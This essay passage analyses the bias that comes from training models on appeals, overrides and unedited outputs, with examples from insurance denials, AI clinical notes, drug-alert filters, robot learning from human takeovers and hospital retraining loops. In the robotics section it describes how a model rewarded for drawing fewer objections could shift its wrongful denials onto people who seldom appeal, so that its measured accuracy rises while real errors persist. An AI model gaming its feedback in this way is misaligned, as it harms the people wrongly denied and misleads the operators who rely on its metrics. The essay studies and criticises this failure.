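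q = c₀o₀ + p × (c₁o₁ − c₀o₀),

so if c₁, c₀, o₁ and o₀ are constant, q rises with p as long as wrongful denials are more likely than rightful ones to end in a reversal.

Counting uncontested decisions as correct can also produce an average error rate that looks fairly good. In the 2019 Medicare Advantage figures, successful appeals amounted to about 6 percent of all denials, while a random sample suggested that 13 percent of denials were wrongful. The error rate would therefore have been off by a factor of about two, compared with six for training on appeals alone.

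Comparisons between groups are much less safe. In 2024, 19.9 percent of CVS Health's denials were appealed, compared with 1.6 percent of Kaiser's. If both overturned 80 percent of appeals, a model trained on their pooled records would learn error rates of 15.9 and 1.3 percent. The records would not show whether Kaiser's denials were really one-twelfth as likely to be wrong.

### Silence as agreement

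If people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones, the lack of a challenge is some evidence that a decision was right. The odds that an uncontested decision is wrong are the odds for all decisions multiplied by (1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are the shares of wrong and right decisions that people contest. In group A, 180 of the 880 uncontested denials are wrongful, or 20 percent, compared with 30 percent of all denials. In group B, 285 of 985 are wrongful, or 29 percent. The lack of a challenge is therefore almost no evidence that a denial in group B was right, but the operator labels every uncontested case in both groups "correct".

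Acceptance by professionals can also be weak evidence that an output was correct, even though they see each output before it takes effect. Singh and colleagues, who otherwise argue for learning from clinicians' responses, describe a hypothetical early-career clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations because she accepts most things, and call her acceptance "nearly uninformative".

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are bad, and she accepts 97 percent of the good ones and 77 percent of the bad ones, or 95 percent overall. Of the recommendations she accepts, 8 percent are bad, only slightly below the original 10 percent, compared with 46 percent of those she rejects. Her rare rejections are therefore worth a second look, but her acceptances mostly just repeat the model's output.

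Some AI software listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. A vendor could easily treat whatever the doctor left alone as correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* includes editing figures for 960 such notes. Doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 143 notes, or 14.9 percent, untouched.

On average, individual doctors changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words. Specialty explains some of that range, since the median was 8.3 percent in family practice and 34.4 percent in otolaryngology. Habit, taste and time pressure presumably explain much of the difference too, because the software is unlikely to have written nearly perfect notes for one doctor and mostly useless ones for another. A model trained on text that doctors left unedited would learn those influences along with accuracy.

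The editing figures can't show how many of the 143 untouched notes contained errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues that allows a rough estimate. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes across 18 experimental set-ups. Statements with no basis in the consultation appeared at a rate of 1.47 percent, and the clinicians judged 44 percent of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If such errors occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36 percent chance of containing at least one and an 18 percent chance of containing a serious one. Products used in clinics may have lower error rates than the experimental average. Still, some of the 143 notes probably contained invented statements, unless doctors left notes unedited only when they were free of errors.

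Doctors' own accounts also suggest that they leave some errors uncorrected. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 current users of these tools, 44 percent said they find errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. While 41 percent said they correct nearly all of it, 16 percent said they correct a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. So when a doctor leaves a sentence unedited, they may have noticed a small error and decided it wasn't worth fixing.

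*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, offers good evidence for counting uncontested decisions as correct. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. After a check that thorough, a lack of edits is strong evidence that a note is correct. But the paper also warns that omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. A vendor that counted unedited notes as correct would therefore get more accurate labels for invented statements than for missing ones, and could end up with a model that leaves too much out.

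Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes are more useful as labels than the text they leave unchanged. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* examined drafts from 200 encounters and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and much less often changed terminology or style. Some edits added specialist detail or reorganised the text, so an edit doesn't always mark an error. But it does show that someone looked at that sentence, while the unedited sentences around it may not have been read.

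Doing nothing can mean accepting a draft or rejecting it, depending on how the software works. A draft note goes into the record unless the doctor changes it, whereas a draft reply to a patient goes nowhere unless somebody sends it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system who were given AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The rest weren't necessarily rejected, because the system wrote a draft for every message and 80 percent of messages received no reply. Many unused drafts may have been good answers to messages that didn't need one.

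### Models that hide drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses so often that they override as many as 96 percent of the alerts. An obvious remedy is to train a model on past responses to predict which alerts a doctor will override, and stop showing them. This assumes that if a doctor saw the warning and prescribed the drug anyway, the prescription was fine. Doctors then get no warning when they write similar prescriptions.

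*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies that used machine learning to improve hospital drug alerts. Two of them predicted users' responses, and neither hospital had put its model into practice. The larger, by Liu and colleagues, used about 3.5 million alerts from one American medical centre. Its best model could filter out 54 percent of alerts while keeping at least 99 percent of those that users had accepted. This doesn't establish that the filter is safe, because the 99 percent leaves out every correct alert that doctors ignored.

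The smaller study, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), is by the team whose review of override studies came up earlier. The team trained five kinds of model on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the identity of the doctor. The best model, a neural network, predicted whether the doctor would accept the alert with 88 percent accuracy. The team proposes showing an alert only when the model predicts acceptance. Otherwise the system would stay quiet or display a passive notice, and the doctor would receive a weekly email listing all the alerts.

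They tested the model only against what doctors did, and even by that standard it would have hidden 13 percent of the alerts that doctors accepted. It could do worse at keeping justified alerts, which is what matters to patients, because the doctor's identity is one of its inputs. Suppose half of all alerts are justified. A careful doctor accepts 90 percent of the justified ones and 10 percent of the others, or 50 percent overall, while a careless doctor accepts 10 percent of both. If the system hides alerts with less than a 20 percent chance of acceptance, the careful doctor keeps the warnings and the careless one loses them all, including the half that were justified. The weekly email might help catch a few mistakes, but some patients would have taken the drug by then.

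Singh and colleagues worry about suppression bias, the accidental loss of good advice that clinicians find hard to follow. The system here deliberately hides any advice that doctors don't follow.

It matters a lot, then, how often doctors wrongly ignore a good alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked this against patients' records in a study of a passive drug-alert system. Only 7.3 percent of alerts were clinically appropriate, which is a strong case for showing fewer of them. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6 percent of alerts, and in those cases the alert was almost twice as likely to have been appropriate as not. Of every 100 alerts, then, about 7 were appropriate and doctors responded wrongly to roughly 4 of those, so they seem to have mishandled around half of the appropriate alerts. The researchers suggest that seeing so many bad alerts had made overriding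 a habit.

On data like these, a model could predict doctors' responses accurately and still be useless for safety. A model that hid every alert would match the doctors' responses 92.7 percent of the time, but it would also remove every warning that a patient needed.

One health system has tried the idea in live use with shingles vaccine reminders. In the six-week pilot described in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, a model that hid reminders clinicians were unlikely to accept cut the number of reminders by 42.2 percent. Clinicians responded to about as many reminders a day as before, and the researchers report only a limited loss of vaccine orders. Vaccine orders are a better test than prediction accuracy because the hospital wants them for their own sake. The setting is also favourable, since a missed reminder can come up again at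 the next visit, whereas there may be no second chance to warn about a dangerous drug combination. And orders still depend on what clinicians accept, so they can't show how many of the hidden reminders were for patients who should have had the vaccine.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that models trained on doctors' responses to alerts may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. To reduce alerts without relying on those responses, it looks for evidence that a patient has safely taken the drug since the allergy was recorded. Whether the patient tolerated the drug doesn't depend on how the doctor responds to the alert.

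Several of the studies that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed predicted prescription errors rather than responses to alerts, and some had people judge the resulting alerts. At an Israeli hospital, the older rule-based software produced alerts for 37.1 percent of prescriptions, and 16 percent of those alerts were clinically relevant. A commercial system called MedAware produced alerts for 0.4 percent of prescriptions, and 85 percent were relevant. Reviewers can therefore check that a system producing far fewer alerts produces ones worth reading, but they can't tell from those alerts how many errors it missed.

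### Predicting who will appeal

An insurer could use the same method on its own denials, predicting which ones patients will appeal and changing those first. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes emails in which staff at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer in the nursing-facility appeals discussed earlier, talked about something close to this. The report is based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers.

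On December 7, 2022, a group of employees met to discuss uses of machine learning at naviHealth, a sister company that managed the insurer's decisions on care after a hospital stay. One director wrote in an email that the group's goal was "making the correct decision early in the process" and so avoiding appeals and reversals. The group discussed collecting better clinical information at the start, and using appeal data to identify cases that might lead to an appeal and act on them earlier.

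A follow-up meeting on January 9, 2023 began with the observation that the company had a high level of appeals and reversals for this kind of care. Participants also discussed how requests came in. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests still arrived through an older portal, and a naviHealth employee explained that the company's own checklist made staff less likely to have to go back to providers for missing information. At the end of the meeting, participants left for later the question of whether machine learning on past appeals could flag similar new cases, so that the company could work out what drove the trend and what it might do in clinical review to "change the outcome of the appeal".

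The director's stated aim is good, since asking for missing notes at the start, as with the knee scans, would spare everyone an appeal. But the Senate staff inferred from the wish to flag likely appeals that the effort to decide correctly may have been aimed at cases likely to be appealed rather than at wrongful denials in general.

The running example shows how much those two aims can differ. Suppose an insurer could predict perfectly which 135 people will appeal, and rechecked only their files with its usual 95 percent accuracy. It would correct 128 denials in advance. Appeals would fall by 95 percent, from 135 to about 7, but wrongful denials would fall by only 21 percent, from 600 to 472. Group B would still have 286 of its original 300 wrongful denials.

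"Change the outcome of the appeal" could also mean something worse, that the insurer learns to write denials that survive appeal. The emails don't establish that anyone at UnitedHealthcare meant this. But the worry is plausible for the industry, since the same report describes a medical director at Humana, another insurer, recommending changes to letter templates that would improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal".

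The emails show that UnitedHealthcare discussed such a model, but they contain no sign that the company built one or used one to decide claims. An open question at the end of a meeting is weak evidence of a plan. UnitedHealthcare and the other insurers consistently denied using AI to make final decisions about care, as Senator Richard Blumenthal acknowledged in a letter to the company for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). In July 2026, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), were still asking which AI tools the company used and requesting its records on appeals of these claim denials.

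### When avoiding objections reduces errors

Robotics researchers deliberately train models to avoid objections, and they have identified fairly precisely when this succeeds.

In some robot training, a person watches the robot attempt a task and takes over when it goes wrong. Older methods train the robot to copy what the person did next, which limits it to the person's skill. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover as the training signal instead. The robot's last step before a takeover scores −1 and every other step scores 0, and the robot learns by trial and error to collect as few penalties as possible. The rationale is that spotting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, a self-driving car should learn to avoid situations where someone has to do that, rather than copy the braking.

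This works only if the supervisor is more likely to take over when the robot's action is worse. In the main version of the model, if the supervisor's own action is better than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ, they take over with probability β, which the simulations set at around 0.95. Otherwise they take over with probability 1 − β, or 0.05. In the terms used earlier, c₁ is 0.95 and c₀ is 0.05 for every action in every situation, and each takeover counts as a reversal. The formula becomes q = 0.05 + 0.90p, so an action with a lower chance of an objection also has a lower chance of being wrong.

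Luo and colleagues compared this supervisor with one who stepped in at random. For the random supervisor, c₁ and c₀ are equal, so you can't learn anything about the action from a takeover. The scores below are for the weakest supervisors they simulated, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | Copying the corrections | Avoiding takeovers based on judgement | Avoiding random takeovers |
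|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10% | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20% | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15% | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The robots far surpassed their supervisors when the supervisors used judgement to decide when to take over. Most of that benefit disappeared in two of the three tasks when takeovers were random. Performance fell less in the third task, hopping, perhaps because training also drew on a small set of earlier data. Results also got worse when Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's judgement less accurate. With a real person supervising, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100 percent success rate.

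They also prove a limit on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best possible. If V is the total reward a way of behaving can expect, then

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[V(best) − V(judgement), V(best) − V(skill)] + δε/(1 − γ).

Here V(judgement) is the reward from acting on the standard the supervisor uses to judge the robot, and V(skill) is the reward from acting as the supervisor actually would. The guarantee depends on the larger of the two, so a clumsy supervisor with good judgement is enough. In the last term, ε measures how often the robot's behaviour differs from the supervisor's, and γ, a number below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. This term grows with δ because the robot gets no feedback on mistakes too small to provoke a takeover. The effort of filing an appeal has a similar effect, since people leave wrong decisions uncontested when appealing would be more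 trouble than living with them.

Appeals fail the condition because c₁ is 0.40 for group A and 0.05 for group B. The robot's supervisor sees every step, so the robot can't reduce takeovers by moving its mistakes out of sight. But a model that makes decisions about the public can reduce appeals by shifting its mistakes to people who rarely appeal. In the running example, 300 wrongful denials in each group produce 135 appeals. If the model instead approved everyone wrongly denied in group A and wrongly denied another 300 people in group B, there would still be 600 wrongful denials but only 30 appeals. Training that rewards fewer objections would strongly favor this change. So avoiding objections reduces errors only if wrong decisions are much more likely than right ones to draw an objection, whoever they affect, and the model can't reduce objections by shifting its errors to people who object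 less.

Later work in robotics suggests that even an attentive supervisor doesn't fully meet the condition. *GAINS* (2026) notes that when a robot acts many times a second, people take over late and inconsistently, so the robot can be penalized for the wrong action. To address this, it has the robot learn the range of results an action might lead to, instead of a single average, and be cautious where that range is wide. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that real users step in when the robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are often poor. A stalled robot may have made its mistake earlier, or may only be slow.

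Researchers have mostly responded by training the robot on a task reward as well as on human interventions. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot earns 10 points for completing the task and loses 0.05 for every other step, whether or not anyone intervened. *Res-HIL* (2026) still penalises the steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last one, but keeps the penalties small relative to the reward for success and stops adding them after a set number of takeovers in each attempt. In *Q-OIL*, the influence of human corrections fades as they become rarer, and the robot goes back to learning from the task reward alone.

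The reward for a robot inserting a peg is easy to define, since the peg is either in the hole or it isn't. An insurer would need to measure whether patients received the care their policies cover, including patients who never complained.

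## What happens when the model is retrained repeatedly

The labels discussed so far all came from decisions by one version of the model. A retrained version makes different decisions, which lead to different appeals.

In the running example, counting uncontested decisions as correct taught the model that reviewers overturn 11.4 percent of denials in group A and 1.4 percent in group B. Suppose the operator wants fewer reversals, so it now approves any request whose predicted chance of an overturned denial exceeds 10 percent. If the model can't tell requests within a group apart, it approves everyone in group A and goes on denying everyone in group B. With another 2,000 requests like the first, the results are:

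| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials, group A | 300 | 0 |
| Wrongful approvals, group A | 0 | 700 |
| Wrongful denials, group B | 300 | 300 |
| Total errors | 600 | 1,000 |
| Overturned appeals | about 128 | about 14 |

Overturned appeals fall by 89 percent while errors rise by two thirds, because 700 people in group A now get something they weren't entitled to and none of them appeals. The model's true accuracy falls from 70 to 50 percent, but its accuracy measured from the log rises from 93.6 to 99.3 percent if uncontested decisions count as correct.

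This count treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful denial does more than about 2.3 times (700/300) as much harm as a wrongful approval, as may well be true for urgent medical care, the second version is better overall. But the operator didn't choose this tradeoff, and group B gets none of the benefit.

### The second round

The next round depends on how the operator records approvals. If the operator counts uncontested approvals as correct, the new log contains 1,000 "approve" labels for group A, 700 of them false. Group B again produces about 14 reversals. The third version therefore makes the same decisions as the second, with more confidence about group A, and the 1,000 errors recur in every later round.

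The operator might instead keep predicting the chance of an overturned denial and enter a zero for every approved request, since there was no denial to overturn. Group A's rate then drops to zero, so the third version denies everyone in group A again. That brings back the 114 reversals, and the fourth version approves everyone. Total errors alternate between 600 and 1,000 for as long as the operator retrains on only the latest log. Pooling the logs from all rounds slows the alternation but doesn't end it. After the first round of approvals, group A's pooled rate is 5.7 percent, and it takes seven more rounds of denials to raise it above 10 percent.

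With chargebacks as labels, the drift would go in the opposite direction. Blocked payments leave no label, so the more customers a fraud model blocks, the fewer recorded errors it has.

### The threshold and the model's precision

The 10 percent threshold isn't a special case. Any threshold between 1.4 and 11.4 percent gives the same result, and a lower one makes things worse:

| Approve if the predicted chance of reversal exceeds | Who gets approved | Overturned appeals | Total errors |
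|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Nobody | 128 | 600 |
| 10% | Group A | 14 | 1,000 |
| 1% | Everyone | 0 | 1,400 |

To minimise errors, the operator should approve a request when a denial is more likely than not to be wrong. In group A, where 38 percent of wrongful denials are reversed, that point corresponds to a predicted reversal rate of 19 percent. In group B, where 4.8 percent are reversed, it corresponds to 2.4 percent, so no single threshold is right for both groups. With a threshold of 10 percent, the operator approves a request from group A once there is a 26 percent chance that denying it would be wrong, but never approves one from group B, because the predicted rate there can't rise above 4.8 percent.

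Retraining can still help if the model separates good requests from bad ones within a group. Suppose it can split each group's denials into 400 doubtful ones, of which 60 percent are wrongful, and 600 solid ones, of which 10 percent are wrongful. The predicted reversal rates in group A are 22.8 and 3.8 percent, so the operator approves only the 400 requests whose denials were doubtful. That corrects 240 wrongful denials and creates 160 wrongful approvals. A model that separated the requests perfectly would approve exactly the 300 people in group A who deserved approval.

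| How well the model separates requests | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Total errors | Overturned appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Partly | 220 | 300 | 520 | 37 |
| Perfectly | 0 | 300 | 300 | 14 |

The worst and best of these models produce the same 14 overturned appeals, so an operator that tracks only reversals couldn't tell the models apart. Group B has 300 wrongful denials in every row because its members can't reach the threshold, even with better modelling.

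### Stable models and the best model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data the model is meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky, for instance, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the model's internal numbers, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the penalty on a case z. The model's average penalty on the data that it brings about is its performative risk:

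PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The best model is the one with the lowest performative risk. Retraining looks for something else, because it fits each new version to the data that the previous version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

If retraining returns the model the operator already has, that model is stable, and further retraining won't change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model can be stable without being the best one, and vice versa.

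The main example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a ½ + θX chance of heads, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. The last term is the performative part, since a more confident prediction makes the coin more likely to land as predicted. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the best model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. When X = 1, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The model with the lowest average squared error has θ = 0.33. It predicts 83 percent, while heads comes up only 77 percent of the time, but its error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. If heads meant that a borrower defaulted, choosing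 this model over the stable one would raise the default rate among borrowers with X = 1 from 75 to 77 percent.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how fast the penalty's slope changes with the model or the data. Roughly, a small change in the model must cause a small enough change in the data. Decision thresholds break this rule. If group A's predicted reversal rate moves from 9.9 to 10.1 percent, 1,000 decisions flip at once. In one of the paper's examples, which also has a threshold, the outcome is 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. The running example behaves similarly when the operator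 enters zeros for approved requests.

Convergence may also be bad news. If the penalty isn't too sensitive to the data and ε is small, stable and best models lie close together, which is the hopeful result in the original paper. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that outside those conditions a stable model can be the worst one available. In their example the model is a single number θ, the data it produces are z = εθ, and the penalty is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting for z gives

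PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to the stable point θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at that point. A model that starts at θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25, and successive retrainings raise it to −0.14, then −0.08, and on toward 0. Each retraining produces the best model for the latest data but makes actual performance worse.

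An operator can easily check whether its model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to check whether the model is the best, the operator would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce. Most research has concentrated on stability, the easier target, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes when and why methods converge to it as a main focus of the field.

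In the running example, the version that approves all of group A is stable if uncontested approvals count as correct, even though it makes 400 more errors than the version it replaced. The theory optimistically assumes that the penalty measures what the operator cares about. Correction labels add a second problem because the model settles on labels that are false. An engineer who saw it stop changing and score 99.3 percent would therefore have good reason to think the work was finished.

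### When the model's outputs become its labels

An operator that counts uncontested decisions as correct trains mostly on its own model's answers, with some human rulings mixed in. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out in *Data Feedback Loops* how far a bias can grow in a similar mixture. Their example was photos on the internet, which some users tag by hand and others tag with a model. A developer later collects the tagged photos to train the next model.

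Training starts with a set of human labels. In each round, the operator adds m new cases labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, then retrains on everything collected so far. The bias is any average that the operator wants to track, such as the share of photos tagged "female". Let δ be the most by which a trained model's outputs can differ from its own training data on this measure. However many rounds follow, the model's bias relative to the original human labels stays within

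(m + k)/m × δ.

Suppose the bias in the training data has levelled off at b. The model adds at most δ, so in the worst case its outputs have a bias of b + δ. Human labels have no bias, so new data with m human labels and k model labels have an average bias of k(b + δ)/(m + k). Setting this equal to b gives b = kδ/m. The outputs therefore have a bias of b + δ = (m + k)δ/m, which is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people and 5δ if a fifth do.

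The result requires the limit δ to hold for any way of labelling the same kind of inputs, and not to increase with the size of the dataset. The mix of inputs must also stay the same in every round, and the human labels must keep coming from the original source, for cases drawn at random from that mix.

The effect of repeated retraining depends heavily on how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose two thirds of a set of photos show nurses, one third show doctors, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. A model that always gives the more likely answer tags everyone as a nurse, so the next dataset has too many photos labeled "nurse". A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual photos, but it keeps the proportions right and δ small.

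Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and δ was small. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions grew by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved over those rounds because the dataset grew tenfold, so training on a model's own outputs isn't always harmful.

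The second task used photos of activities such as cooking, in which people had labelled about 70 percent of the subjects female. The first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. With δ at about 20 points, the bias could in theory reach its maximum, and it nearly did. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" for 97 percent of photos when it supplied 80 percent of new labels, and for 95 percent when it supplied half. Extra human labels made little difference when the model exaggerated the imbalance so strongly.

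In the third task, a small language model completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theory's limit, probably because the condition on δ didn't hold. Training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, reduced the final average to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

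In the first round of the running example, people review 135 cases and the model labels the other 1,865, so (m + k)/m is about 15. A bias of 2 points per version could then grow to almost 30. Even that limit isn't guaranteed, because the reviewed cases aren't a random sample. They come from people who chose to appeal, mostly in group A. The operator's threshold also makes δ very large, because the next version approves all of group A's cases, while reviewers approved 11.4 percent of them.

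Taori and Hashimoto assume that people don't change in response to the model. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, consider applicants who do, such as students who see what last year's admissions model rewarded and prepare accordingly. In a small example, two of the four people in the first training set are qualified. Four new applicants then improve their files, and three of them become truly qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them qualified. After two more people are labelled by hand, one qualified and one unqualified, the share of positive labels in the training set has risen from 50 to 70 percent, and the next model is more lenient.

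Xie and Zhang prove that, if each model fits its training data perfectly, the acceptance rate rises in every round. When human labels are scarce enough relative to the model's own, the rate tends towards 100 percent. In their experiments, this tended to happen when there was one human label for every 20 model labels. The share of applicants who are qualified can fall, since people have less reason to improve when almost everyone gets in. Xie and Zhang optimistically assume that applicants improve honestly. If group A learned that the operator approves everything, many of the new requests might have no merit, and the log would still record each approval as correct.

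### When treatment changes the outcome

Hospitals face another kind of feedback loop. A model predicts that a patient will die or deteriorate, and staff act on the prediction, which changes what happens to the patient. The hospital records the result, which becomes a label for the next version of the model.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated how a model's false predictions of death could cause patients to die, using records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10 percent of whom died. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors switch the patient from treatment to palliative care and the patient dies. Of 1,000 intensive-care patients, about 100 would have died anyway. If the model wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 900, the hospital records 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model's mistakes.

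The researchers reset the alarm threshold after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20 percent in the recorded data. On separate patients with unaltered outcomes, the rate kept climbing over 50 updates. The simple model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients who die above those who survive, barely changed, even though the alarm went off for more and more healthy-looking patients. In another test, with a different type of model, a version trained on data up to 1997 and never updated outperformed one updated every year on the altered labels. The yearly updated version would have outperformed the fixed one if the labels had been clean.

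The false positive rate rose fastest when the simulated doctors always followed the model, and more slowly when they followed it only some of the time. The best remedy was to exclude from retraining every new patient the model had predicted would die, which came close to removing exactly the false labels.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined which choices make the loop worse, still assuming that every false alarm becomes a label. A threshold chosen to maximise F1, a common accuracy score, gave an initial false positive rate of 19 percent. A threshold set for a 9 percent rate was slightly less accurate at first but performed better on average after a few years. With a starting false positive rate of 20 percent, large neural networks got worse much faster than simple models because they can memorise more of the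 false labels. Updating more often made no clear difference when the training set kept all the old data, but it did harm when older cases dropped out.

In the same study, methods that search for mislabelled examples found random label errors fairly well in data on people's incomes but had more trouble with errors that the model itself had caused. On credit data, none of them found the model-caused errors better than chance. Automatically cleaning a log of correction labels may therefore miss such errors, because a label that repeats the model's mistake agrees with the model's prediction.

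*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) examines the opposite situation, in which the alarm is right and treatment works. A patient arrives with dangerous signs, the model predicts death, doctors intervene, and the patient lives. The record then links those signs with survival. If the next version of the model is trained on enough of these records, it will underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

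The team used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. For the retraining test, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on the first, then simulated its use in each later period and retrained it after each one. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct alarms that doctors acted on and that led to a good outcome. The lowest rate above zero was 5 percent, at which 19 out of 20 correct alarms did not change the patient's outcome.

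Even that made the model worse. The researchers set each version to catch 90 percent of deaths and compared it with a model whose alarms had no effect. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. In the main test, on intensive-care deaths, it was 0.27 after one retraining instead of 0.44, which means 73 false alarms per 100 survivors instead of 56. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. Over all rounds, specificity averaged 0.60 without any interventions, 0.48 when 5 percent of correct alarms saved a patient, and 0.41 when half did. In the version published in a medical journal a year later, the mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

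Successful treatment may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients the model correctly classified as safe died of neglect. If one patient in ten dies, that adds about four unexpected deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly the number of lives saved at the 5 percent rate. To keep catching 90 percent of deaths, the next version has to flag patients who look healthy, which lowers specificity.

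A successful model can also spoil the data for a different one. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of kidney injury and so prevented some of the deaths that would have followed the injury. They then trained a new model to predict death. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 if 5 percent of the correct kidney warnings worked, and to 0.54 if half did. Leaving out patients whose care a model had influenced, or marking them in the new model's data, only partly fixed the problem.

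*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for risk scores in general. Suppose patients of some type have a 30 percent risk of collapse, and extra monitoring cuts it to 10 percent. The first score is 30 percent, so the hospital monitors them and 10 percent collapse. The retrained score is 10 percent, so the hospital stops monitoring them and 30 percent collapse again. Each score matches the collapse rate in the period before it, but the hospital's response to the score then changes that rate.

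All these results come from simulations with assumed rates of trust and success. Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure these rates for a deployed model in a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Since October 2020, the model, CHARTWatch, has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The team surveyed staff and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next for the patient.

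The team then simulated retraining with a range of values informed by the survey. The setting closest to CHARTWatch gave an alert a 10 percent chance of saving the patient, far above Vaid and colleagues' lowest setting. Yet AUC changed by less than 2 percent at any one retraining. That is reassuring in the short run, but the losses added up over successive rounds, and the work on false alarms suggests that AUC can miss part of the harm. Removing patients who had an alert and then did well seemed to help. The retraining was simulated, and nobody has yet reported how a live hospital model performs over several real updates.

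### How far the clinical results apply to corrections

In the hospital studies, the label accurately records whether the patient lived or died, but that outcome depended on care that the previous version of the model had prompted. The next version is therefore trained to predict what happens to such patients with that care, when the hospital wants to know what would happen without it.

Appeals and overrides usually don't change what the correct decision was. Whether a knee scan met the policy's rules doesn't depend on whether the insurer denied the claim or the patient appealed. Retraining does change which mistakes people report, and therefore which labels the operator gets. Because the correct decision stays the same, an expert can reopen an old claim and find out what it should have been. In that way the problem is easier than predicting which patients would die without treatment, since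 no expert can find out what would have happened to a treated patient without it.

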